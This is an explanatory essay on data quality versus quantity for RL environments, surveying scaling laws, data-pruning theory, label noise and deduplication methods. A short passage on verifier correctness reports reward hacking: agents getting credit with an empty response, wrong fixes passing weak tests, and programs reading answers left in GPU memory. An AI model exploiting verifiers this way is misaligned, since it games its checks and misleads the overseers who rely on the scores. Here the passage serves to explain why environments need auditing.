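# Data quality versus quantity: what pretraining and fine-tuning results imply for reinforcement learning environments

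## The question and the background it needs

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by letting it attempt tasks, scoring the attempts, and adjusting the model so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. For large language models, this happens in RL environments, each of which consists of a task, the setting in which the model attempts it, and a verifier (the program or model that turns an attempt into a reward). A typical programming environment contains a software repository with a known bug, tools for editing and running the code, and a set of tests that should pass only when the bug is gone. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), described this kind of training as the major new stage that emerged in 2025.

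People who build environments on a fixed budget can either generate thousands and check almost none of them, or build far fewer and audit each one. Auditing is slow. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), which deals with test tasks rather than training tasks, recommends replaying a sample of tasks to confirm that they can be solved, testing the checker on valid alternative answers, comparing its judgments with human ones, and reporting how often it rejects correct work.

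Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment startups and AI developers for the research institute Epoch AI, and were told that a task usually costs $200 to $2,000. One million dollars therefore buys 5,000 tasks at the bottom of the range or 500 at the top. The price has to cover any checking, though a high price does not prove that anyone checked the task. Running the tasks also costs money. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) assume 64 attempts per task, 500,000 tokens per attempt and $15 per million tokens, or $480 per task per training run. Over five runs, that is $2,400 per task, so the 5,000 cheap tasks would use $12 million of computing and the 500 expensive ones $1.2 million. The estimate needs some caution because its attempt length is a projection from about 100,000 tokens in 2025, and because the three work at a company that builds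 environments.

Developers have tried both approaches. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) reports that daVinci-Env synthesized more than 45,000 environments from over 10,000 code repositories. It also lists EnvScaler, which uses one agent to probe edge cases and another to inspect the results, and has produced 191 verified sandboxes. *Fara-1.5* (2026) describes six synthetic environments, including an email program, a calendar and a marketplace, which its developers filled with coherent, realistic data. These counts are not directly comparable. Barber and Denain note that some people use "environment" for a single task and others for a whole collection, and that one imitation spreadsheet program can support hundreds of tasks.

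Cheap environments can still be checked. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) generates fictional worlds by rule, without a language model, so the environments cost nothing extra to produce and a program can verify them exactly. The choice between many environments and few is hardest where no such rule exists, which includes much of the office and software work that developers now want models to do.

### The argument from precedent

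Many people settle the question by analogy with earlier stages of training. They argue that curated data beat bulk data in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, that environments are the training data of RL, and that curated environments will therefore beat bulk environments.

The argument from pretraining and fine-tuning results to reinforcement learning environments has two steps, and either can fail. The first is that the earlier results show quality beats quantity. A small data set can outperform a larger one because someone removed duplicates from it, because a stronger model wrote it, or because it happens to resemble the test, and only some of these reasons correspond to anything an auditor of environments does. The second step is that the lesson carries over from imitating text to earning rewards. Someone could accept all the earlier results and still reject the conclusion, arguing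 that a model copies a flaw in a text but learns to exploit a flaw in a verifier.

A related claim appears in debates about how fast AI will progress. The forum post *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, whose title suggests skepticism, relays the view that developers have so far scaled up RL on very poor environments because they could not find enough decent ones quickly, and that performance will rise a good deal once they get good ones. Outsiders have trouble checking this directly because little about the market for environments is public, so published results on text data are an obvious substitute.

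The conclusion could also be true for reasons unrelated to precedent. Erdil and colleagues argue for expensive tasks on the ground that data and computing complement each other, so a developer who spends $2,400 running a task gains little by saving a few hundred dollars on making it. That argument requires an estimate of how much a better task improves the trained model, and the precedents are one source people use for it.

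### Pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

In pretraining, the model processes a very large body of text and learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one). Suppose the text contains "The kettle is on the stove", and after "The kettle is on the" the model gives "stove" a probability of 0.25. Its loss on that token is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Training adjusts the model to make "stove" more probable, and at a probability of 0.5 the loss would be 0.69. The held-out loss is the average loss per token on text that the model did not train on, and lower is better. Training raises the probability of the token that comes next in the text, whether or not the text is true. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) gives the size of Common Crawl, a public collection of scraped web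 pages, as around 250 billion pages. With so much text available, selecting pretraining data mostly means discarding it.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the training of a pretrained model on example prompts and answers. The objective is usually still to make the given tokens more probable, but the tokens now come from an answer that somebody chose as a good one. When the prompts are instructions, people also call it instruction tuning. Teaching material from the University of New Mexico gives the example prompt "I'm feeling overwhelmed with work. What should I do?" A model fresh from pretraining treats this as a passage to continue, and might well add more of the same complaint. An SFT example would pair the prompt with a helpful reply, and after training on enough such pairs, the model replies instead. The finished model in the university's demonstration had also gone through RL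 on human feedback, so its behavior was not due to SFT alone. Pretraining and SFT are both forms of imitation, because in each the developer supplies the text and the model learns to assign it high probability.

In RL with a verifier, the developer supplies a task but no model answer. In the example of the repository with the bug, the model makes eight attempts at a fix. The tests pass for two of them, so the verifier gives those two a reward of 1 and the others 0. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes GRPO, a common training method, along with related methods. In GRPO, the trainer compares each reward with the group's average, which here is 0.25. The two passing attempts are 0.75 above the average and the six failures are 0.25 below it. The trainer scales these differences by the spread of the rewards, then makes the successful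 attempts more likely and the failures less likely. If all eight attempts had failed or all had passed, every difference would be zero and the model would have learned nothing from the task.

These methods differ greatly in how much feedback they give the model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* explains that pretraining gives the model something to learn from at every token, whereas RL on machine-checkable tasks may need thousands or even millions of tokens to produce any signal. A pass-or-fail reward then carries at most one bit of information. Counts of SFT examples and RL tasks therefore measure different things, and a number from one cannot be applied directly to the other.

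The boundary between the stages is also less firm than the argument from precedent implies. Some of Barber and Denain's interviewees described developers running a model in an environment, keeping the successful attempts and using them as SFT examples. The SFT precedents apply fairly directly to an environment used this way, although a faulty verifier would let bad examples into the set. Li and colleagues, however, point out that an environment can make its tasks harder as the model improves, while a text corpus stays fixed. An environment's value therefore need not be settled when it is built.

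### Power-law scaling

More data of the same kind does help in pretraining, but the gains become expensive. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained large models on subsets of one text collection, stopped each run when held-out loss ceased to fall, and fitted the results with

L(D) = (D_c / D)^0.095

where L is the held-out loss in nats per token, D is the number of tokens in the training set, and D_c is a constant of about 5.4 × 10¹³ tokens. This is a power law: each multiplication of the data by a given factor multiplies the loss by another fixed factor. Ten times the data multiplies the loss by 10^−0.095, or about 0.80. To halve the loss, the data must grow by a factor of 2^(1/0.095), which is about 1,500.

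The value of D_c depends on how one divides text into tokens and has no deeper meaning. The exponent determines how quickly the loss falls as the data grows. The fit covers training sets from 22 million to 23 billion tokens, a factor of about 1,000. Over that range, the formula takes the loss from about 4.0 nats to about 2.1, still slightly more than half. Halving it would take a factor of 1,500, which is beyond the range of the experiments. Kaplan and colleagues also observe that the curve has to flatten before the loss reaches zero, since no model can predict text perfectly.

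A law like this makes curation attractive, and curation could help in two ways. If each curated token were worth ten ordinary ones, the loss would be 20 percent lower at every data set size, but the next halving would still take 1,500 times the data. If curation instead doubled the exponent to 0.19, halving the loss would take only about 38 times the data, and the advantage over bulk data would grow with scale. (Both cases are invented for illustration.) Anyone who cites a precedent for quality over quantity should say which effect it shows, because a one-off saving like the first can disappear if curated tokens cost more than ten times as much as ordinary ones.

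The exponent may depend on the text itself. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) derives the exponent for data-limited training from two measurable properties of a corpus: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance, and how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as the model sees more preceding text. The paper compares this theory with small models trained on two corpora. If the theory is right, selecting different text could in principle change the exponent, though the theory does not imply that any given filter will change it.

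Kaplan and colleagues trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, keeping only links with at least three points of net approval from other users. The best-known curve for "more data" therefore describes data that had already passed a rough quality filter. It also describes loss under imitation, and does not directly show how often a model trained by RL will complete a task.

### Four things called quality

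"Quality" covers at least four properties, and a data set can have any of them without the others.

| Property | In a set of texts | In a set of RL environments |
|---|---|---|
| Non-redundancy | The documents do not repeat one another in wording or meaning | The tasks differ in more than names and numbers |
| Informativeness | The text still has something to teach this model | The model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails |
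| Relevance | The text resembles what the model will later have to handle | The task resembles the work that the model will later have to do |
| Correctness | The statements or answers are right | The task has a solution, and the verifier rewards correct attempts and no others |

Correctness, variety and relevance are separate properties of training data. A thousand copies of "7 × 8 = 56" are correct but almost entirely redundant. Adding "7 × 8 = 54" gives the set more variety but introduces an error. A valid proof in number theory may be new to the model and free of error, yet help very little if the model will be used to handle airline refunds.

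Albalak and colleagues similarly distinguish two aims of data selection. Diversification reduces redundancy by removing items that resemble each other, while distribution matching selects for relevance by keeping items that resemble a chosen target. They note that the target can be precise, such as a particular language, or ambiguous, such as "high-quality" data. In practice a filter has to use something measurable. If it scores web pages by their similarity to Wikipedia, the score measures only that similarity, even if it is called "quality".

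Unlike the other three, informativeness depends on the learner. A small model can learn from a multiplication table that a large model already knows. In RL, a task may be useless at the start of training, when the model always fails it, then useful for a while, and then useless again once the model always succeeds.

Li and colleagues judge environments by correctness, diversity, complexity and fidelity. Diversity corresponds roughly to non-redundancy, complexity to informativeness, and fidelity to relevance. A high-fidelity environment isn't always relevant, however. For example, a very faithful copy of an airline's booking site may be irrelevant to a model that will write code.

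These distinctions matter for the argument from precedent because evidence about one property is weak evidence about another. If removing duplicates improved a model in an experiment, that is a reason to remove duplicate tasks from a set of environments, but not to hire people to inspect verifiers.

Correctness is also where environments differ most from texts. Li and colleagues require that a task can be executed, has a valid solution, and comes with a reliable verifier. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) makes the same separation between task and verifier for test suites. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the skill in question. Outcome validity means that a positive verdict indicates success.

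Their examples show how each can fail. The benchmark τ-bench includes requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and it gave credit to an agent that knew nothing about ticket rules and returned an empty response. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, a wrong repair can pass because the tests miss an edge case. The setting can also be at fault. KernelBench, which tests low-level code for graphics processors, left the right answers in the processor's memory, where an agent's program could read them.

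A verifier can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a wrong attempt that it rewards, such as an incomplete bug fix that passes the tests. A false negative is a correct attempt that it rejects, as when a checker accepts only "1,200" and the model writes "1200".

Reviewers cannot reliably find either kind of error by reading through an environment. They can find and delete a false sentence in a corpus, but a verifier has to score attempts that nobody has written yet. A reviewer can therefore approve the task, the reference solution and the test code and still miss an odd attempt that passes when it should fail. During RL the model produces a very large number of attempts, and any that pass earn the reward.

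## Data pruning that beats power-law scaling

Data pruning means scoring training examples and discarding some of them before training, based on their rank. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) claimed that good pruning can replace power-law scaling with exponential scaling, which is a larger gain than saving a fixed share of the data. They point out that under a power law, cutting a model's error from 3 percent to 2 percent might take ten times the data. Under exponential scaling, a few carefully chosen examples would be enough.

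"Quality" here means informativeness alone, since every label in their theory is correct.

### The perceptron model

The theory concerns the perceptron, a simple classifier that multiplies each of N input numbers by a weight, adds up the results, and classifies the input as positive or negative by the sign of the sum. One perceptron, the teacher, has fixed weights and provides the correct label for every input. A second perceptron, the student, is trained on these labeled inputs to recover the teacher's weights. The pool contains P random inputs, and the theory depends on the ratio P/N, the number of examples per weight.

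Pruning then takes four steps:

1. Train a probe, which is another student, on the pool for a very short time.
2. Compute the margin of each example. This is the probe's weighted sum for that input, with the sign reversed if the correct answer is "negative".
3. Keep the fraction f of the examples with the smallest margins and discard the rest.
4. Train a new student from scratch on the examples that remain.

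The smaller an example's margin, the harder the example is to classify. Suppose the teacher has two weights, both equal to 1. The input (3, 2) gives a sum of 5 and the input (0.6, −0.5) gives 0.1, so the teacher labels both positive. A student with weights of 0.8 and 1 gets the first right, with a sum of 4.4, but the second wrong, with a sum of −0.02. Only the second example reveals the error in the student's weights.

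The student's error rate on new inputs is the angle between its weights and the teacher's, divided by 180 degrees. A student that is 18 degrees off gets 10 percent of new inputs wrong.

### Hard examples or easy ones

Which examples to keep depends on the size of the pool. Sorscher and colleagues found that when there are many examples per weight, a student trained on the hardest examples does much better than one trained on a random subset of the same size. When there are few, training on the hardest examples does worse than training on the random subset, and keeping the easiest works better. Easy examples show roughly where the boundary between positive and negative examples lies, which a student with little data has not yet learned. Once a student has learned this, only examples close to the boundary add much. They found the same switch when they trained an image classifier on subsets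 of CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. They suspect that earlier researchers, who had recommended keeping hard examples, missed it because they started from large data sets.

*Hard Way, The Only Way* (Dohmatob, 2026) derives which examples are best to keep for a student trained to minimize squared error. If the pool is large and both the labels and the difficulty score are perfect, the trainer should keep only about 2N examples, all close to the boundary, and this number does not grow with the pool. The error is then about 0.23 × N/P. With N = 40 weights and a pool of P = 4,000, the trainer keeps 80 examples and the student gets 0.23 percent of new inputs wrong. By the same formulas, a student trained on all 4,000 gets about 2.4 percent wrong. Fewer than 2N examples don't determine the weights well enough, and keeping many more adds redundant examples. The trainer should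 also leave out the very hardest examples, although including them only raises the constant from 0.23 to 0.27.

Some of that tenfold gain comes from using squared error, which penalizes a student for being too far on the correct side of the boundary. With this loss, training on the full pool reduces the error only in proportion to 1/√P. The students in the 2022 theory are trained to separate the two classes by as wide a gap as possible, and their error falls in proportion to 1/P without pruning.

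For small pools, Dohmatob finds that it is best to keep the easiest 54 percent of examples if the score used for pruning is perfect, and to keep everything if the score is poor. Even the best pruning can't make up for having far too little data. A student with 100 weights for every example still has an error of about 47 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

### Why the kept fraction has to shrink

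Without pruning, the error in the 2022 model falls in proportion to 1/P, so doubling the data halves it. If a trainer always keeps the hardest 20 percent of the pool, however large the pool becomes, the error at first falls exponentially with the number of examples kept, then returns to the same power law with a smaller constant. A fixed pruning rate therefore gives a one-time gain, like the case in which each curated token is worth ten ordinary ones.

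To beat power-law scaling, the trainer has to prune harder as the pool grows. With the best combination of pool size and f for each number of kept examples, the error falls at least exponentially as that number grows. Random examples become less useful as the student improves, because fewer of them fall where its predictions are still uncertain. A larger pool contains more of these informative examples, and harder pruning selects them. In the theory, the information from each additional kept example then levels off at 1 nat rather than falling to zero, so each one shrinks the set of weights that still fit the data by a factor of about 2.7.

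The error falls exponentially only in the number of examples kept after pruning, but the discarded examples also have to be supplied. Dohmatob states the result in terms of the pool size, P, and the error falls much more slowly by that measure. Even with perfect pruning, it is proportional to 1/P, so halving it takes twice as many candidates, although the number kept stays at 2N.

Candidates are nearly free when they are photographs or web pages that somebody has already collected, but a developer of RL environments pays for every candidate task, including the ones it discards. If the buyer of 5,000 cheap tasks could drop three quarters of them without loss, the running cost implied by Erdil and colleagues' assumptions would fall from $12 million to $3 million, but the $1 million spent on making the tasks would not be recovered. If the pruning theory applies to RL environments at all, it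 supports making many tasks and selecting among them. People cite "quality over quantity" in favor of both this policy and the different one of building a few tasks with great care.

### The limit set by an imperfect score

A perfect difficulty score requires a probe whose weights already match the teacher's, and anyone with such a probe would not need to train a student. Sorscher and colleagues therefore also analyzed the case where the probe's weights differ from the teacher's by some angle.

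A probe at 10 degrees to the teacher misclassifies about 5.6 percent of new inputs, and one at 20 degrees about 11 percent. Even probes this accurate severely limit how much data can usefully be pruned. With a large pool, a trainer gains nothing by keeping less than 24 percent of the data when using the 10-degree probe, or less than 46 percent when using the 20-degree probe.

This happens because, as the trainer keeps fewer examples, the remaining ones crowd onto the probe's boundary. That boundary crosses the teacher's at an angle, so most points on it lie some distance from the teacher's boundary. If the inputs are scaled so that the average squared distance from the teacher's boundary is 1 over the whole pool, the average among the kept examples approaches sin²θ, where θ is the angle between probe and teacher. This is about 0.03 at 10 degrees and 0.12 at 20 degrees. With a perfect score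 (θ = 0), it would approach zero. Once the kept examples stop getting closer to the teacher's boundary, discarding more just loses data.

This limit also ends the exponential scaling. With the 10-degree probe, the trainer should keep at least 24 percent of the examples, which is 240,000 from a pool of 1 million and 2.4 million from a pool of 10 million. Because the fraction can no longer shrink as the pool grows, the power law returns. A better score delays this return but does not prevent it. For small angles the minimum fraction is proportional to the angle, so a 5-degree probe should allow pruning to about 12 percent.

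The same pattern appeared on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. When the images were ranked with a probe trained for only 4 epochs (full passes over the data), the error stayed above a power-law floor. When the probe was trained for 40 epochs, the error fell below that floor.

Nobody can express the gap between an environment reviewer's judgment and a task's true usefulness as an angle. But if the reasoning carries over, a developer with an unreliable ranking of tasks should discard fewer of them than one with a good ranking, and at some point should stop discarding even with an unlimited budget for checking.

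### Tests on image classifiers

Sorscher and colleagues tested the predictions by training standard image classifiers called ResNets on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 classes. They scored each example in SVHN and CIFAR-10 with EL2N, which is the distance between a network's output and the correct label, averaged over about ten briefly trained networks. For ImageNet they used a memorization score, which measures how much more likely a model is to classify an example correctly if that example was in its training set.

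In all three cases, the best combinations of pool size and pruning beat power-law scaling. The evidence for exponential scaling is most detailed on SVHN, where an exponential curve fit the results of 300 additional models, trained near the best combinations, much better than a power law did. Scaling could still return to a power law beyond the fitted range, as the paper's theory predicts for any imperfect pruning score.

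About 20 percent of ImageNet could be removed. The table gives the top-5 accuracy of a ResNet-50 (how often the correct class is among its top five predictions) for random removal and for five of the ten scores compared. Without pruning, accuracy was 90.85 percent.

| How the images were ranked | 80% of images kept | 60% of images kept |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 89.88 | 88.21 |
| Memorization | 90.66 | 89.03 |
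| Distance from the nearest cluster center | 90.47 | 88.55 |
| Disagreement within a large ensemble | 90.31 | 89.36 |
| Number of ten varied models that get the image wrong | 89.06 | 88.48 |
| Largest influence on any test image | 89.80 | 88.06 |

Removing a fifth of the images by memorization score lowered accuracy by about 0.2 points, against about 1 point for removing them at random. Seven of the ten scores did better than random removal at that level, and three did worse. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation from retraining, since the same model's accuracy can move by about half a point when it is trained from a different random start. Several of the scores had worked well on smaller data sets, but most of them scaled poorly to ImageNet. ImageNet may also be an unusually difficult case, because its makers had already removed many uninformative pictures.

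Memorization was among the best scores, but it takes too much compute to be practical. Distance from a cluster center takes far less. A model trained without labels groups similar images, and the most typical images, those closest to the center of their group, are treated as easy. These easy images are often near-copies of one another, which led to semantic deduplication as an extension of this work. A compute-heavy score might still be worthwhile if many developers trained on the same pruned set.

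Pruning by any of the scores made the classes less balanced. In some classes nearly all the images counted as easy, so discarding easy images removed most of the class. Sorscher and colleagues guaranteed each class at least half the images it would have kept under equal pruning, and results were worse without this rule. A mixed set of RL tasks could become unbalanced in the same way. If most spreadsheet tasks are easy for a model and most debugging tasks are hard, discarding the easy tasks would leave it with little spreadsheet work to practice on.

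Fine-tuning data could be pruned much further. A vision model pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet did as well after fine-tuning on a selected 10 percent of CIFAR-10 as on all of it, and sometimes better. This fits the theory, because a pretrained model already has the coarse information that easy examples provide, but such a model may also have little left to learn from CIFAR-10. Pruning the pretraining data helped less, but ResNets pretrained on half of ImageNet still matched those pretrained on all of it after both were fine-tuned on CIFAR-10.

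### When some of the labels are wrong

The perceptron analysis assumes a teacher that never makes mistakes. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) drops this assumption and separates errors in the labeler, which supplies the training answers, from errors in the score that ranks the examples. If both are excellent and data are plentiful, keeping the hard examples is best. If the labeler is poor but the score is excellent, a trainer who must discard a fixed share of the data should keep the easy examples.

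A poor labeler's boundary runs at an angle to the true one, and the labeler misclassifies the examples between the two. Very close to the true boundary, its labels are little better than random. A trainer who keeps the hardest examples therefore keeps a large share of the wrong labels. RL developers who drop tasks by difficulty face a similar ambiguity, because a task that a model never solves may be hard or may have a verifier that rejects correct work.

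Dohmatob and colleagues also simulated four combinations of small or large pools with good or poor labels, comparing hard examples with random subsets of the same size. Using the whole pool gave the lowest error except when the pool was large and the labels were good, in which case discarding most of the data gave lower error.

Their ImageNet results are consistent with this. They trained a model on part of the data, had it label images, and used it to choose which of those images to keep. Keeping easy images worked better when the model had trained on 160,000 images, and keeping hard ones worked better when it had trained on 1.2 million. The amount of data and the quality of the labels rose together, so the experiment does not separate their effects.

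Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025) show in *Scaling Laws Revisited* that if a fraction η of yes-or-no labels is flipped at random, D examples are worth about D × (1 − 2η)² clean ones. With 10 percent of the labels flipped, 1,000 examples are worth about 640 clean ones, so matching 1,000 clean examples takes about 56 percent more data. This estimate holds only if the flips are unrelated to the content of the examples, which is not true of the mistakes made by a poor labeler or by a verifier with a fixed loophole.

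### From images to language models

The exponential result comes from perceptrons and image classifiers. In language model pretraining, the next token counts as the right answer even if the document is nonsense, which affects any difficulty score.

*When Less is More* (2023) studied data pruning for the pretraining of large language models, where perplexity is a natural score. Perplexity is the exponential of a model's average loss per token. A model that gives the next word a probability of 0.25, as with "stove" earlier, has a perplexity of 4 on that word, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. The higher a text's perplexity, the harder the text is for the scoring model to predict.

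However, documents can be hard for very different reasons. A proof in an unfamiliar branch of mathematics and a page of scrambled menu items from a badly scraped website both have high perplexity. A legal notice that appears on thousands of sites has low perplexity, but a clear explanation of a common topic may too. The perceptron setting has no equivalent of the scrambled page, so the rule of keeping the hardest examples cannot be applied directly to web text. The best filter for web text also depends on how much compute the developer has, because a small set has to be repeated more often.

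Subramanyam and colleagues studied corruption in language data directly. They propose the formula

L = A / N^α + B / (D^β Q^γ) + E

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters in the model, D is the number of training tokens, and Q is data quality, which equals 1 for clean data and falls towards 0 as corruption increases. The other letters are constants to be fitted. They trained translation and general language models on three amounts of data with seven levels of injected noise. The formula predicted the loss well, and moderate corruption did fairly little harm. In this formula, cleaning the data reduces the middle term by a constant factor and leaves the exponent β unchanged, so it is a one-off saving. The experiments do not show that selection could never change the exponent, because the form of the equation assumes a fixed β and the noise was not a matter of redundancy or difficulty.

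The most direct attempt to apply pruning theory to language models concerns fine-tuning for mathematics. Dohmatob and colleagues collected published scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition, for versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. On the full 2024 competition, fine-tuning on 59,000 examples gave 53.3 percent, and fine-tuning on 1,000 selected from those gave 56.7 percent. The competition has 30 problems, so the gap is about one problem, but the smaller set did as well with one fifty-ninth of the data. On the hardest AIME problems, scores rose clearly with more data, from 28.4 percent with 1,000 examples to 52.1 percent with 10,000 and 64.9 percent with a million. However, a set of 114,000 examples scored only 47.9 percent, and the sets came from different sources, so they differed in more than size.

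They explain the contrast by saying that the Qwen model is a strong labeler for most of the competition but a weak one for its hardest problems. In their theory, the labeler supplies the training answers, yet they also write that a larger model, such as DeepSeek's R1, produced the solutions in the small-data recipes. If so, the Qwen model's weakness on hard problems is weak evidence about whether its training answers were correct. A simpler explanation is that a thousand examples are enough to bring out skills the model already has but too few to teach it new ones, which would be consistent with the CIFAR-10 fine-tuning result.

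## Removing duplicates: exact, near and semantic

Deduplication removes repeated material from a pool of training data. Unlike data pruning, it needs no score for each example, only a way to compare examples. "Quality" here means non-redundancy, which a program can measure without judging merit, so a page of gibberish that appears only once will stay in the pool.

Exact deduplication matches identical passages, near deduplication matches documents with mostly the same words, and semantic deduplication matches documents with the same meaning.

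### Identical passages

Comparing every pair of documents takes too long. C4, a widely used collection of cleaned web pages, has 360 million documents and therefore about 6.5 × 10¹⁶ pairs. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) avoids these comparisons by using a suffix array. The program joins the whole data set into one long sequence and alphabetically sorts every suffix, meaning the text from a given position to the end. This puts passages that start with the same words next to each other.

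The word "banana" illustrates the sorting. Its suffixes in alphabetical order are a, ana, anana, banana, na and nana. The neighbors "ana" and "anana" share their first three letters, so "ana" must occur twice in the word. The real tool uses tokens instead of letters, and two neighbors must share at least their first 50 tokens to count as a repeat. The tool then removes the shared passage from one of the documents and keeps the rest of that document. One pass down the sorted list finds every repeat, so the time needed grows in proportion to the size of the data.

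### Near-duplicates

A suffix array can miss pages that fill in the same template with different words. Lee and colleagues found pages in C4 that advertised flights in identical sentences, with only the cities, months and number of flights changed. The usual tool for these is MinHash, which estimates how many short word sequences two documents share. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, used it as follows:

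1. Split each document into 5-grams, which are all its runs of five consecutive words.
2. Convert every 5-gram to a number with a hash function, which in effect assigns numbers at random but always gives the same text the same number. Record the smallest number for each document.
3. Repeat this with 112 different hash functions, and divide the 112 results into 14 buckets of 8.
4. Treat two documents as duplicates if all 8 numbers match in at least one bucket.
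5. Group documents that match directly or through other documents, and keep one from each group at random.

The method works because the chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity, J, which is the number of 5-grams they share divided by the number of different 5-grams in the two together. The chance that the program treats them as duplicates is therefore

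P = 1 − (1 − J⁸)¹⁴

This is about 5 percent when J is 0.5, 77 percent when J is 0.75, and over 99.9 percent when J is 0.9.

Suppose two flight advertisements each have 104 words, and so 100 5-grams. If they differ in one word in the middle, they share 95 of 105 distinct 5-grams, J is about 0.9, and the program will almost certainly catch them. If they differ in four words spread across the text, they share 80 of 120, J is 0.67, and the chance of catching them falls to 43 percent. RL tasks generated from one template could escape detection in the same way.

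Lee and colleagues used many more hash values per document, then checked each candidate pair by counting the token changes needed to turn one document into the other.

### Duplicates in meaning

Two news reports of the same event can share almost no 5-grams. SemDeDup, which Abbas and colleagues published in 2023, looks for such duplicates by comparing embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a pretrained model computes for a document, and documents with similar meanings get similar lists. SemDeDup embeds every document, groups the embeddings into clusters, and compares pairs only within each cluster. When documents' embeddings are closer than a threshold, it keeps one document and drops the others. With 100 million documents in 10,000 equal clusters, this takes about 5 × 10¹¹ comparisons instead of 5 × 10¹⁵, but it misses duplicates in different clusters.

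The method also works on video. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes applying it to training videos grouped into 10,000 clusters. The developers kept the highest-resolution copy from each set of duplicates and removed about 30 percent of the data.

Choosing a similarity threshold is difficult. According to *CuraWeb* (2026), existing systems typically use a fixed cutoff, such as a cosine similarity of 0.95 (where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction). *CuraWeb* found clusters of web pages in which up to 99.96 percent of the documents were duplicates. To remove these without deleting technical documents that were merely similar, it replaced the fixed cutoff with a weighted vote for similarities between 0.90 and 1.

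*D4* (2023) adds diversification to deduplication. According to *SoftDedup* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), it combines SemDeDup with Sorscher and colleagues' clustering method, which ranks examples by distance from the center of their cluster. Deduplication drops a document because another one is very close to it, but diversification can also drop a document with no close neighbor because it is typical of a crowded cluster. For example, a tomato soup recipe might differ from every other recipe in the pool and still add little to the thousands of soup recipes already there.

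### Memorization and test overlap

Lee and colleagues used suffix arrays and MinHash to look for duplicates in four standard data sets. Although some duplicates had already been removed from C4 and from RealNews, a collection of news articles, MinHash marked 3 percent of documents in C4 and 13.6 percent in RealNews as near-duplicates, compared with 0.4 percent in a set of Wikipedia pages. One 61-word sentence about wedding design appeared more than 61,000 times in C4.

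"Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better" trained three 1.5-billion-parameter models, one on the original C4, one on C4 deduplicated with MinHash and one on C4 deduplicated with suffix arrays. Each model generated 100,000 passages without a prompt, and a token counted as memorized if it belonged to a run of at least 50 tokens copied exactly from the training data. After one epoch, the share of memorized tokens was 1.9 percent for the original data, 0.19 percent for MinHash and 0.14 percent for suffix arrays. The MinHash result is a useful check because MinHash does not specifically target repeated 50-token passages.

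The effect on general ability was smaller. All the models predicted new C4 pages about equally well if those pages had no near-copy in the training data. On Wikipedia text, the model trained after suffix-array deduplication had a perplexity almost 3 points lower than the model trained on the original data, even though it was trained on less text. This is probably a real improvement, since smaller models retrained from different random starts varied by about 1 point.

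Duplicates between training and test data can also inflate a model's test results. Using MinHash, Lee and colleagues found a near-copy in the training data for 4.6 percent of C4's validation documents (the ones set aside for testing) and 14.4 percent of RealNews's. They also examined Transformer-XL, an earlier language model trained on a set of news sentences. Its perplexity was 10.1 on test sentences that had a near-copy in the training data and 23.6 on those that did not. The overlap lowered its perplexity on the full test set to 21.8, which made the model look somewhat better than it was. Developers who buy RL tasks from several suppliers should check for this overlap too, since a training task may also appear in the suite they use to measure progress.

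### When removal makes the data worse

Lee and colleagues observed no disadvantages to removing duplicates, though they did not investigate possible harms. Penedo and colleagues found one when they built FineWeb, a data set of 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl snapshots of the web, taken over about ten years. They first ran MinHash across all the snapshots together, from newest to oldest, which reduced about 36 trillion tokens to 4 trillion. A model trained on 350 billion of those tokens did little better than one trained on data with the duplicates left in. When they instead ran MinHash separately within each snapshot, 20 trillion tokens remained, and the resulting model did as well as one trained on RefinedWeb, a strong existing data set.

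To find out why, they examined a 2013 snapshot. Deduplication across all snapshots had kept about 31 billion of its tokens and removed about 460 billion. They deduplicated the removed text on its own, then trained one model on it and another on the kept text. The model trained on the removed text was better. The kept text had more advertisements, keyword lists and badly formatted pages.

Deduplication across snapshots has this effect because it changes how often pages appear relative to each other. Suppose a good reference article appears in 90 snapshots and a page of advertising keywords appears in one. The original data would contain 90 copies of the article and one of the keyword page, but the deduplicated data would contain one of each. Penedo and colleagues suspect that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing groups of duplicates with hundreds of thousands of copies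 each, and that removing small groups can do harm.

The comparison gives less evidence about the harm from seeing the same page repeatedly. A sample of 350 billion tokens is about 1 percent of the 36 trillion, so a page with one copy in each of the 96 snapshots would appear in the sample about once. A developer who trained on all the data would train on all 96 copies, and so would have more reason to remove the duplicates.

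Many of the same people extended the work to more than 1,000 languages in *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025). They tested each step on nine languages and removed duplicates across all snapshots within each language. Removing duplicates usually helped, but the benefit varied a great deal, with no clear relation to how much text a language had. They also recorded how many copies of each page they had found. In French and most of the other languages they checked, their later filters rejected an unusually high share both of pages that had appeared only once and of pages with the most copies.

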